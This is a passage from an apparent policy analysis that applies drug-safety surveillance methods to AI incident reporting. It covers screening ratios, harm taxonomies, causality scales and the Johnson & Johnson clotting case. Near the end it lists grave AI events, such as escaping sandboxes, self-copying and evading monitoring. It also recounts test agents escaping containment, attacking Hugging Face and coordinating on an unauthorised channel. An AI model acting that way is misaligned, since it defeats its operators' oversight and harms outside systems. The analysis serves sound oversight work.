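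Recording exact versions can leave too few reports per version to screen. If a developer updates its model every month and users send 24 reports of a fault in a year, each version has about two, below the usual minimum of three. Analysts should therefore store the exact version but be able to group versions, as drug-safety analysts group MedDRA terms.

### Naming the harm

Several organisations have published schemes for classifying AI harms, and the three best known divide them up differently. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells a man to double his dose of a blood thinner. He does so and spends two nights in hospital with internal bleeding. The table shows how an analyst might code the report under each scheme, and how the coding would change if a pharmacist had stopped him from taking the extra dose. The AI Incident Database uses several schemes at once, including one from Georgetown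 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and another called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which classifies technical causes.

| Scheme | Coding of the hospital case | If the pharmacist had stopped him |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI incident: injury or harm to health | A "hazard", not an incident |
| MIT, by cause | Caused by the AI, unintentionally, after release | The same |
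| MIT, by type of risk | False information, or overreliance by the user, or a failure of the system | The same |
| AI Incident Database, CSET | Tangible harm to physical health that has occurred | Potential harm |
| AI Incident Database, GMF | Goal: answering questions. Method: language model. Cause: marked "potential" unless somebody has established it | The same |

None of these schemes suits screening very well. The OECD's "harm to health" category would group this man with a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, a grouping even broader than all nervous-system disorders. MIT's scheme has 24 narrower subdomains, but the report fits at least three, so two careful coders might classify it differently. The GMF scheme requires a technical cause, which a reporter rarely knows, though an investigation may establish it later.

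Coding the outcome and the system's behavior separately would help. MedDRA already has terms for outcomes such as internal bleeding, so a new vocabulary would need to cover only what the AI did, in terms about as narrow as "advised wrong dose of a medicine", "encouraged self-harm" or "entered another system without permission". Medical-device regulators already do this, using one set of international codes for what went wrong with the device and others for what happened to the patient.

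*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports how consistently coders applied such codes to a random sample of 150 AI incidents involving children. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm, 0.67 on how the system had failed and 0.58 on whether to flag a possible worst case. The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use.

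In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers applied the international device codes to 179 safety notices and reached an agreement score of 0.80. The comparison with the children's incidents is loose, because manufacturers write safety notices in technical language and most of the children's incidents came from news coverage. But regulators have refined the device codes through use, whereas *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the designers of three AI schemes tested them on 39, 41 and about 100 incidents. Disagreement between coders scatters reports of the same fault across several codes, which weakens its signal.

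Analysts must also agree on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched two public collections for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's results, one record remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database's 12 records for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, mostly because one summarised an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking and another covered chatbot characters on several platforms.

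*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sets out a sensible rule for merging records of the same incident. One harmful event or continuous episode is one incident, and later lawsuits or fines belong to it. When in doubt, analysts keep records separate, because wrongly merging them deletes a real case, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. Even with better merging, these collections would not be suitable for disproportionality analysis. As Dai and colleagues point out, they mostly hold news events about any AI system, so analysts can count events by type but learn little about how one system behaves.

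### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA already receives reports about medical devices that use AI, of which it had authorised 950 by August 2024. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to its device database, MAUDE. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, even if nobody was harmed.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 823 such devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports. Malfunctions accounted for 857 reports (91%), injuries for 84 and deaths for two. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI.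 The counts in their table don't support the 98% figure, since the four most-reported types of device account for 82%.

Many reports lacked basic facts, and AI devices fared worse than devices in general.

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

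The missing dates would be the most damaging for a chatbot, because without a date nobody can tell which version was running. In some cases the manufacturer had asked for more information, but the user did not reply.

Babic and colleagues also found reports whose category did not match the written account. Both "deaths" involved users of the glucose monitor whose relatives said the device was not responsible. In one "injury" report, a heart scan missed a patient's disease because a human analyst made a mistake. All three still qualify as adverse events, but it would be misleading to count them as failures of the AI.

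The number of reports was a poor guide to danger. Many of the glucose monitor's 231 malfunction reports described users' own mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system that sends heart monitor alarms to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both it had failed to deliver an emergency alert. Ren and colleagues studied 903 AI devices and found no American report or European safety notice for 826 of them. Companies recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no report or notice, although a search by product name may have missed some reports.

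Some AI faults appear only when somebody compares predictions with outcomes for a whole group, so no individual report can reveal them. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. A doctor who sees one healthy patient with an 80% score has no reason to report it, because that score leaves a 20% chance that the patient is healthy.

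They therefore propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have substantially changed a device's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it, and report whether similar patients receive similar results. They also suggest better quality control of reports, tests of performance in different groups of patients, and labels that describe the people on whom a company trained and tested its device. A more radical option is to rely less on individual reports and more on continuous monitoring by manufacturers, hospitals and regulators together. Quarterly updates might suit a hospital device, but they may be too slow for a problem like the faulty GPT-4o update, which lasted about a week.

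### A fault that every product shares

Even with complete reports and agreed terms, disproportionality analysis can't detect a fault that affects every product equally. Take five assistants with 10,000 reports each, of which 300 in each case describe dangerous medical advice. For any one of them, the PRR is:

(300 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1,200 ÷ 40,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.03 = 1

All five assistants look normal. If the fault became ten times as common in every assistant's reports, it would appear in 30% of each assistant's reports, and each PRR would still be 1. This holds even if the assistants differ in size, because any common share cancels out.

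Drugs can share side effects too. Almost all opioids cause constipation, but their PRRs for constipation are high because the database also contains thousands of drugs that don't cause it. A database of AI reports might contain a handful of assistants that companies trained in similar ways on similar data, and many smaller products built on the same few models.

A regulator could instead compare each assistant with its own past. If 3% of reports about the old version describe dangerous medical advice and 9% of reports about the new version do, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for the new version is 3. This works even if all five assistants acquire the fault around the same time, but it misses a fault that was there from the start. A news story or a new report button can also change the mix of reports without any change in the model.

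Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by estimating the rate of harm per conversation. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the roughly four million conversations Americans had with them about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and in four million of about 12 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. A regulator who saw only the rising total would conclude that the chatbots were getting worse.

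The estimate depends on applying OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of use was falling. Allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use was growing while the harm per conversation was falling, and a 10% chance that both were growing. Their model could not classify the remaining 32%.

A comparison with people could reveal a long-standing fault that every chatbot shares. Reviewers could put the same 5,000 questions about medicines to several chatbots and to pharmacists' telephone lines, then count the dangerous answers. If the chatbots gave ten and the pharmacists one, the regulator would have evidence of a common fault, though with so few errors it would want a larger sample. Complaint counts would work less well, because people complain about pharmacists to somebody else and for different reasons.

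### Dominant products and organised reports

A dominant chatbot can mask a smaller product's fault, as Pfizer's vaccine masked Moderna's in VAERS. Suppose the largest chatbot supplies 80% of all reports, and 5% of its reports concern self-harm. A small companion app with the same 5% share would have a PRR of only about 1.2, even if the share for every other product were 1%. One product could dominate reports in this way, since ChatGPT received 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI services, according to Mengesha and colleagues. A regulator should therefore run every screen twice, with and without the largest product.

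Organised false reports are a greater threat to AI screening than to drug screening, because millions of people have opinions about AI companies and a language model can write hundreds of plausible complaints in different words. If a small assistant has 1,000 reports, of which ten (1%) concern self-harm, and its rivals have the same share, its PRR is 1. If hostile users then send 200 invented accounts of self-harm, the share rises to 17.5% and the PRR to 17.5. Software that looks for duplicates may not catch them if every account is different.

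A campaign can also hide a fault. If 50 of an assistant's 1,000 reports concern self-harm, compared with 1% for other products, its PRR is 5. Someone who wanted to protect the company could send 4,000 trivial complaints about slow answers. The self-harm share would fall to 1% and the signal would disappear, even though all 50 reports were still in the database. Drug databases have the same weakness in principle, but fewer people have a motive to exploit it, and knowingly filing a false VAERS report is a crime.

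The best defence against fabricated reports is to check them against something the sender can't invent. When a user presses a report button, the application could attach a code that lets the regulator confirm that the conversation took place. Analysts could then count accounts instead of reports and calculate each ratio twice, once with all reports and once with only the confirmed ones. Relatives and other third parties may have no access to the conversation, so the regulator should keep their reports and check them in other ways.

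Confirming a report would not prove that it was sincere. Dai and colleagues write that some users provoked alarming answers during the GPT-4o episode to show what the model would do. These conversations were genuine, and the answers may have revealed a real weakness, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### Comparing a product's users with each other

Another approach avoids the need for other products altogether. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare the people who report harm from a system with everyone who uses it. If a group makes up 10% of users but 30% of reports, something about the system may be harming that group in particular. Their test checks each group for overrepresentation as reports arrive. It requires the regulator to choose a factor, β (beta), in advance and then weighs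 two hypotheses:

- **Null hypothesis:** the group's share of reports is less than β times its share of users.
- **Alternative:** the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users.

The groups can overlap, and analysts can define them by any recorded feature. Dai, Gradu and colleagues use age, sex and race. For AI, a group could also be the conversations that used a particular model version or tool.

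#### How the test accumulates evidence

The version preferred in the paper works like a gambler betting against the null hypothesis. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the cut-off is 20% of reports. The gambler starts with $1. With a moderate bet, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If half of the reports come from the group, the $1 becomes more than $300 after 50 reports. The real test adjusts the size of the bet according to what would have worked on the earlier reports.

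The test flags the group if the money ever reaches a fixed amount, equal to the number of groups divided by the false-alarm chance the regulator will accept. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, the amount is $290. A gambler who can't gain on average has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching it, so the chance of at least one false alarm across the 29 groups is at most 10%. This holds even if analysts check after every report, whereas repeated checks with an ordinary significance test make a false alarm more likely.

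#### From reports to risk

Overrepresentation among reports is not the same as greater risk, because some groups report more readily. The two are related by a version of the formula for comparing products:

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative reporting

Here relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's reports per case of harm divided by the average. If relative reporting is no more than some limit b, and the test shows the group is overrepresented by at least β, then the relative risk is at least β/b. Dai, Gradu and colleagues give an example in which no group reports more than 25% above the average, so b is 1.25. If the test flags a group at β = 1.75, its true relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If b were 1.75, the same result would be compatible with no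 extra risk.

A value of 1.25 for b may be too optimistic. Dai, Gradu and colleagues also tested their method on American mortgage applications, using three simulated patterns of complaints from unsuccessful applicants. The group most likely to complain did so at 1.4, 2.3 or 2.7 times the average rate, depending on the pattern.

#### The VAERS replay

Dai, Gradu and colleagues then asked how soon the test would have linked myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination to young men, a link that later studies confirmed. They ran the test on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from CDC figures. The table shows the results of the betting-style test.

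| β | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | After 61 reports, on 23 March 2021 | After 241 reports, on 8 May |
| 2.5 | After 69 reports, on 28 March | After 259 reports, on 11 May |
| 3 | After 80 reports, on 5 April | After 302 reports, on 15 May |

The 61 reports are all the myocarditis reports VAERS had received by then, from people of any age and either sex. A faster version of the test flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February, but its guarantee against false alarms is only approximate. The result also depended somewhat on the order of the reports. When Dai, Gradu and colleagues shuffled them 100 times, the betting-style test flagged some group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

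The choice of β = 2 was based on the assumption that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reporting. It did not mean that the test was looking for a doubled risk. If the assumption holds, a group overrepresented by more than a factor of two must have filed at least some reports of real myocarditis, but the vaccine may not have caused those cases. Young men develop myocarditis more often than most other people without a vaccine, so a test that compares their share of reports with their share of vaccinations might flag them even if the vaccine caused no cases. Proof that the vaccine was responsible had to come from studies of rates.

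#### What the test needs

The replay began after somebody had already picked out myocarditis. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest that early case studies would have drawn attention to it. A regulator without that clue would have to test every group for every event. With 10,000 possible events and 29 groups, the gambler would then need to reach $2.9 million instead of $290. If the evidence built up at the same pace, this would take about two and a half times as many reports, or roughly 160 for the young men. That is a modest increase for searching every event, but the search again requires an agreed list of events, which AI lacks.

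The test also requires data on the mix of users. Dai, Gradu and colleagues had no count of vaccinations for men aged 18 to 29, so they estimated that group's share by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were in that age group by the share who were male. The estimate would be wrong if, say, young women were more likely than young men to be vaccinated early. The basic test also treats each group's share as fixed, but the mix of vaccinated people changed each month as more age groups became eligible. An AI developer can count conversations by model version, but it often has to guess its users' ages, and some people use chatbots without an account.

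The test can still miss faults that affect every group equally. If an assistant gives bad medical advice to every group at the same rate, no group will be overrepresented in the reports, however dangerous the assistant is. Small differences also take many reports to detect. In the mortgage simulations, the betting-style test needed between about 400 and 640 reports on average at β = 1.2, and between about 4,600 and 16,400 at β = 1.8.

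The assumption about reporting rates is the hardest to defend, because reports alone cannot confirm it. If teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users and 25% of its reports of self-harm, they may be at greater risk, or their parents may be more likely to report. A regulator could check by reviewing a random sample of conversations, as it would to measure underreporting. If 6% of teenagers' harmful conversations in the sample had been reported, compared with 3% for users as a whole, relative reporting would be 2. The overrepresentation of 2.5 would then imply a relative risk of only 1.25.

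## Catching grave events from one or a few reports

Shrinkage keeps a single report from standing out in the statistical screen, so drug regulators also have a clinician read every report of certain grave events. The clinician judges whether the drug could have harmed the patient, and analysts estimate how many such cases would have happened without the drug. AI regulators could copy both steps, but the estimate helps only with harms that are rare without the product.

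### The list of designated medical events

The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of designated medical events, which are inherently serious conditions that medicines often cause. The list has 62 entries, according to *EMA releases list of medical events*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. They include anaphylactic shock, blindness, liver failure, pancreatitis and ventricular fibrillation, a disordered heart rhythm that can kill within minutes. Each entry is a MedDRA term, so software can pick out reports of these events.

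The 62 designated events are serious conditions that many unrelated types of drug can cause. The agency leaves out problems specific to one product and conditions that are common in the general population. It excludes heart attacks, which are at least as dangerous as pancreatitis, because many of the reports would describe heart attacks that would have happened without the drug. The agency has a separate, much longer list of "important medical events", with 7,525 terms in January 2023, to help staff decide whether a report is serious.

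When a report of liver failure arrives for a new drug, a reviewer reads it regardless of its disproportionality score, asks for missing records and looks for similar cases. If the reviewer still suspects the drug, the agency's safety committee can close the matter, ask for more data or recommend a change to the product information. The agency calls the list a safety net and does not treat it as complete.

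The evidence that the list speeds up warnings is weak. Researchers compared 919 signals of designated events with 3,601 signals of other events, all published between 1986 and 2020. By the year before publication, the median designated-event signal had 15 reports in the World Health Organization's database, and the median signal of another event had 20. In both groups, the median time from the first report to publication was nine or ten years. If reviewers usually acted on the first report, the report count and the delay would both be much lower for designated events. The study covered only published signals, and reviewers may have worked from fewer reports than the global database held.

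Good documentation made more difference. When the reports gave nearly all the basic facts, such as the date of onset, the dose, the patient's age and the outcome, signals for designated events appeared a median of two years after the first report. Grave cases may attract better records, so documentation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a regulator needs a complete report to act on it alone.

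### Judging a single case

A clinician reviewing a case considers the timing of the event, its other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again. Improvement after stopping is evidence that the drug caused the event, and a return of the event on re-exposure is stronger evidence.

The Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981, turns these judgments into points. An unknown answer scores zero.

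| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes explain the event? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the event return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
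| Did tests find the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event worsen with a higher dose or ease with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence, such as a scan, confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the link "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

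Suppose a woman develops blood clots a week after a single-dose vaccine. Scans confirm them, and she has no other likely cause. She scores 2 for timing, 2 for the absence of other causes and 1 for the scans, a total of 5, so the link is probable. If she also takes a contraceptive containing oestrogen, which can cause clots, the reviewer may decide that it could explain the event. Her total then falls to 2, and the link is only possible. No case like hers can reach 9, because nobody can stop a vaccine after the only dose or safely repeat it as a test.

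The WHO-UMC scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, uses categories instead of points. Reviewers choose between certain, probable, possible and unlikely, with two further categories for reports that lack information. "Certain" requires plausible timing, no other explanation and a plausible response when the patient stops the drug, along with recurrence on re-exposure if the question is still open. A reaction can be "possible" even if another drug or a disease would explain it equally well. The scale leaves more to the reviewer's judgment than Naranjo's point score does.

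Reviewers often disagree when they have no scoring system. In the 1981 study that introduced the Naranjo scale, two physicians and four pharmacists each judged 63 suspected reactions. They agreed with one another on 38% to 63% of cases when they used only the usual definitions of the categories, and on 83% to 92% when they used the scale. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because people who follow the same checklist can make the same mistake.

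Researchers have begun to automate causality assessment. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divides the task among four language-model agents, which search the medical literature, check the drug's label, identify objective signs and reason about the case. In a test on 215 FAERS reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs, the agents assigned the same final category as human experts to 79.4% of pairs, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.59. Earlier tests with single models had reached 63% and 72%.

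In that test, the software relied on a junior assessor to read the agents' explanations and turn them into scores. A junior assessor also drafted the expert scores, which a senior colleague reviewed. The hardest question was whether something else could have caused the event. Agreement on it was 85.4%, but the chance-corrected score was only 0.27 because most pairs had the same answer. Lopez and colleagues used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. For now, software could gather the evidence for each case quickly, but a clinician would still have to decide on other causes, the question that changed the score for the woman with clots by three points.

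### Six reports after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, made by its subsidiary Janssen, on 27 February 2021. Between 19 March and 12 April, VAERS received six reports of women with a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Americans had received 6.86 million doses, so there were 0.87 reports per million doses (Shimabukuro, 2021, *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*).

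An expert group reviewed the cases on 12 April. The next day, the *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended pausing use of the vaccine, 25 days after the first of the reports and six weeks after the first doses.

The case for pausing depended much more on the details of the reports than on their number. Clots and low platelets rarely occur together, since a shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding. European doctors had just described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus to carry its genetic material. All six women developed symptoms 6 to 13 days after the dose. Five were tested for the antibody that causes a similar reaction to heparin, a common anti-clotting drug, and all five tested positive.

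The matter was also urgent because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, may be dangerous in this condition, and four of the six women had already received it. Schuchat and Marks said the pause was partly to make sure doctors knew how to recognise and treat the cases. A label change months later would not have helped patients then on their way to hospital.

Doctors found more cases once they knew what to look for. The first row of the table covers only clots in the brain's veins combined with low platelets. The later rows also include clots elsewhere in the body, so part of the increase comes from a wider definition.

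| Reports up to | Cases | Deaths | Doses | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2021 | 6 | 1 | 6.86 million | 0.87 |
| 21 April 2021 | 15 | 3 | 7.98 million | 1.9 |
| 31 August 2021 | 54 | 8 | 14.1 million | 3.83 |
| 18 March 2022 | 60 | 9 | about 18.6 million | 3.23 |

*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pause ended. On 23 April, the CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning about the clots. By then, 13 of the 15 confirmed cases were in women aged 18 to 49, a rate of seven per million doses in that group. The pause reduced the share of Americans willing to take this vaccine from 49% to 19%.

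The early reports also gave an incomplete picture of who was at risk. All six patients were white women, and the first 15 cases included no men. The FDA later confirmed cases in men and women of a wide range of ages, although women aged 30 to 49 had the highest rate.

The FDA first called a causal link plausible, then stated in December 2021 that the evidence supported one. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, give four reasons: the unusual combination of symptoms, the clustering in time after the dose, a plausible biological mechanism, and the occurrence of the same syndrome after another adenoviral vaccine. In May 2022 the agency restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one. HealthDay (2022) reported three confirmed cases of the syndrome after mRNA vaccines by the end of August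 2021, or 0.00855 per million doses. The rate after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was about 450 times as high.

One case occurred before the vaccine went on sale, when a young man in the company's trial developed the same combination eight days after his injection. At a rate of 3.23 cases per million doses, a trial that vaccinated 21,895 people had only about a 7% chance of including even one case. Farizo and colleagues say that investigators could not determine the cause, because some trial participants had medical conditions that may have predisposed them to clots. That was a reasonable conclusion from one patient, but only later reports could show how much the case mattered, and someone had to remember it when those reports arrived.

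### How many cases to expect

Analysts can check a cluster against chance by estimating how many cases would have happened without the product:

expected cases = people exposed × yearly rate of the illness × share of a year at risk

The real number will vary around that estimate. If analysts expect 0.5 cases, chance alone will produce none 61% of the time, one 30% of the time and two 8% of the time. Three or more will occur only about 1.4% of the time, so even three reports deserve attention. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of exactly k cases as e^(−E) × E^k ÷ k!, where E is the expected number.

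Shimabukuro applied the method to women aged 20 to 50, who had received 1,402,712 doses. The vaccine had been in use for 41 days, and recipients had been at risk for half of that on average, or 5.6% of a year. At a background rate of one case per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases is 1,402,712 × 0.00001 × 0.056, or 0.79. Because estimates of the background rate differ, he repeated the calculation for four values. The last column adds the chance of six or more cases if the vaccine had no effect.

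| Background rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases | Six reports ÷ expected | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.2 | Less than 1 in 250,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 7.6 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 5.1 | About 1 in 700 |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 3.8 | About 1 in 180 |

The bottom row deserves the most weight, because these clots are about three times as common in women as in men and the rates are for the whole population. In addition, one of the six patients was 18, too young for the group whose doses Shimabukuro counted. Without her, the lowest ratio would be 3.2. According to Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021), he called the analysis "relatively crude" and claimed only that the excess was at least threefold.

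The choice of group also affects the result. Shimabukuro looked at younger women because all six cases were in younger women, and narrowing the group after seeing the cases makes any cluster look more striking. Across all 6.86 million doses, the same method gives between 1.9 and 7.7 expected cases, so six reports would be unremarkable. The finding still holds because the background rates include every clot of this type, most of them in people with normal platelets, so the expected number of clots with low platelets must have been far smaller.

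Underreporting can only lower the observed count in this comparison. The method predicts about 48 coincidental clots for the 84.7 million doses of Moderna's vaccine, using the same period at risk and a rate of one per 100,000. VAERS had three reports, all with normal platelets. The vaccine almost certainly didn't prevent the other 45, and doctors had no reason to report most of them. A count below the expected number therefore provides little reassurance, but a count above it is a warning even when reports are missing. This holds only if the count doesn't include cases that fail to meet the definition.

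### Why counts fail for suicide

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people a year die by suicide, or roughly nine per 100,000. At that rate, about 108,000 users of a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year, or 2,070 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

The user count and the rate are both rough estimates. With 800 million users, there would be about 1,400 coincidental deaths a week. With 1.2 billion users and a rate of 14 per 100,000, close to the American one, there would be about 3,200. Users also differ from the world population, since few are young children and some turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Under any of these assumptions, thousands of coincidental deaths would occur every week or two.

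A regulator who received 30 reports in a week could conclude nothing from the number, because it would be about 1% of the expected deaths, just as Moderna's three clots were a small fraction of the number expected. If the chatbot raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, it would cause about 1,000 extra deaths a year, or 21 a week, but chance alone moves a weekly total of 2,070 by up to about 90 in either direction. Chance matters less over a full year, so complete death records for a year would show the excess, but only if somebody knew the users' normal suicide rate to within a fraction of 1%.

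A single case can still provide evidence because a chatbot conversation, unlike a pill, leaves a record of what it did. With the family's consent, a reviewer could read the transcript and check whether the person mentioned suicidal thoughts before they began using the chatbot heavily, whether the chatbot directed them to a crisis line or a relative, and whether it ever encouraged them to die or to hide their plans. An exchange that ended minutes before the death is more worrying than an unrelated one three weeks earlier.

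Investigators can also repeat the exposure without endangering anyone, which doctors rarely can. They could feed the saved conversation into the same model version 1,000 times and count the dangerous replies. If 300 of the replies encouraged self-harm, the fault would be easy to reproduce. A fault that appeared only once would be rare but would still recur among hundreds of millions of users. The developer would have to keep old versions and their settings, including any memory of the user's earlier conversations, or investigators would be testing a different product.

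Neither a transcript nor a replay can show that the person would otherwise have lived. A reviewer using Naranjo's question about other causes would often find a history of depression or a recent loss, and would still rate the case only "possible". But a regulator doesn't need to resolve this before ordering a fix, because a system that encourages a user to die has failed whether or not its encouragement caused the death.

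### An AI list for human review

The European agency's criteria apply to AI with one change. "Grave" has to also cover events that could have done catastrophic harm but didn't, as in the test for fast reporting. An event should go on the list if it is grave, if the AI system is a likely cause, and if it would rarely happen otherwise. A first version of the list could have six entries.

| Event | Why one report is enough |
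|---|---|
| An agent gets past a safeguard to leave its test environment or enter an outside system | The damage depends on which system it reaches, and many copies may be running |
| A model copies its own weights, or starts copies of itself, without permission | Nobody may be able to recall the copies |
| A model disables, evades or falsifies its monitoring | Later incidents may leave no record to report |
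| A model gives a user substantial, usable help towards a weapon that could kill many people | One successful user could cause the whole harm |
| A system controlling a vehicle, medical device or industrial plant continues after an operator's command to stop | The operator's last safeguard has failed |
| Someone dies or is seriously injured by self-harm after a conversation in which the system encouraged it | Deaths alone are too common to be informative, but the conversation is direct evidence |

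Three of these are also acts that should always trigger a fast report, but this list determines which reports a person must read on arrival, including those from victims and users, who have no legal deadline. The reviewer would first confirm that the event happened, then ask the developer to preserve its logs, and finally find out whether the same model version was running elsewhere. The statistical screen would still handle invented court citations, wrong doses that nobody took, and suicides with no sign that a chatbot played any part.

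As on the fast track, the regulator should narrow any heading that brings in mostly trivial reports.

### Testing the list on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

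The victim therefore noticed first and didn't know whose product was involved. Its report would still have qualified under the first entry on the list, although a drug report that named no suspect drug would be nearly useless. An AI reporting system has to accept reports that don't name the product. A reviewer who received Hugging Face's account on 16 July could have asked every company running large numbers of agents to search its logs for those dates, and OpenAI might have found the cause a few days sooner.

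The list would have been more useful several weeks before the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behavior behind the attack to more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Each escape would have qualified for review on one report, but the evidence was inside OpenAI, so the list would have helped only if someone had reported it.

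OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face with outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, for an independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the behavior that had emerged in May. By contrast, CDC and FDA physicians reviewed the clotting cases themselves and could ask for any record they thought relevant.

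Hugging Face published its account of the attack in late July, and OpenAI gave a presentation on 5 August. The 37-page OpenAI report and the 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood both appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Shimabukuro, by contrast, presented the six women's symptoms, test results and treatment to a public meeting 26 days after the first report. His task was easier, since six medical files take less time to read than the logs of hundreds of agents.

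Later findings changed the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A reviewer who closed the case in July would have missed this coordination, which may be the more important fault.

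That suggests adding a seventh entry to the list for agents that coordinate through a channel their operators did not set up. Safeguards that contain one agent may fail against hundreds working together, and a statistical screen would not flag the attack because the usual rule for merging reports counts the whole attack as one incident.

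## Estimating harms that have not yet happened

Statistical screening and case review both start from reports, so neither can detect a harm that has never occurred. Regulators can use the absence of cases to put an upper limit on how common the harm is. For a few drug harms, regulators can also estimate the rate of a severe event from a milder one that comes before it. AI testers have begun to count milder events too, but nobody knows how often these would lead to a disaster.

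### What zero cases allow

If a harm occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent uses is about e^(−np), as in a drug trial. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a regulator who has seen no cases in n uses can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300,000 uses without a case, for example, the true rate could still be 1 in 100,000.

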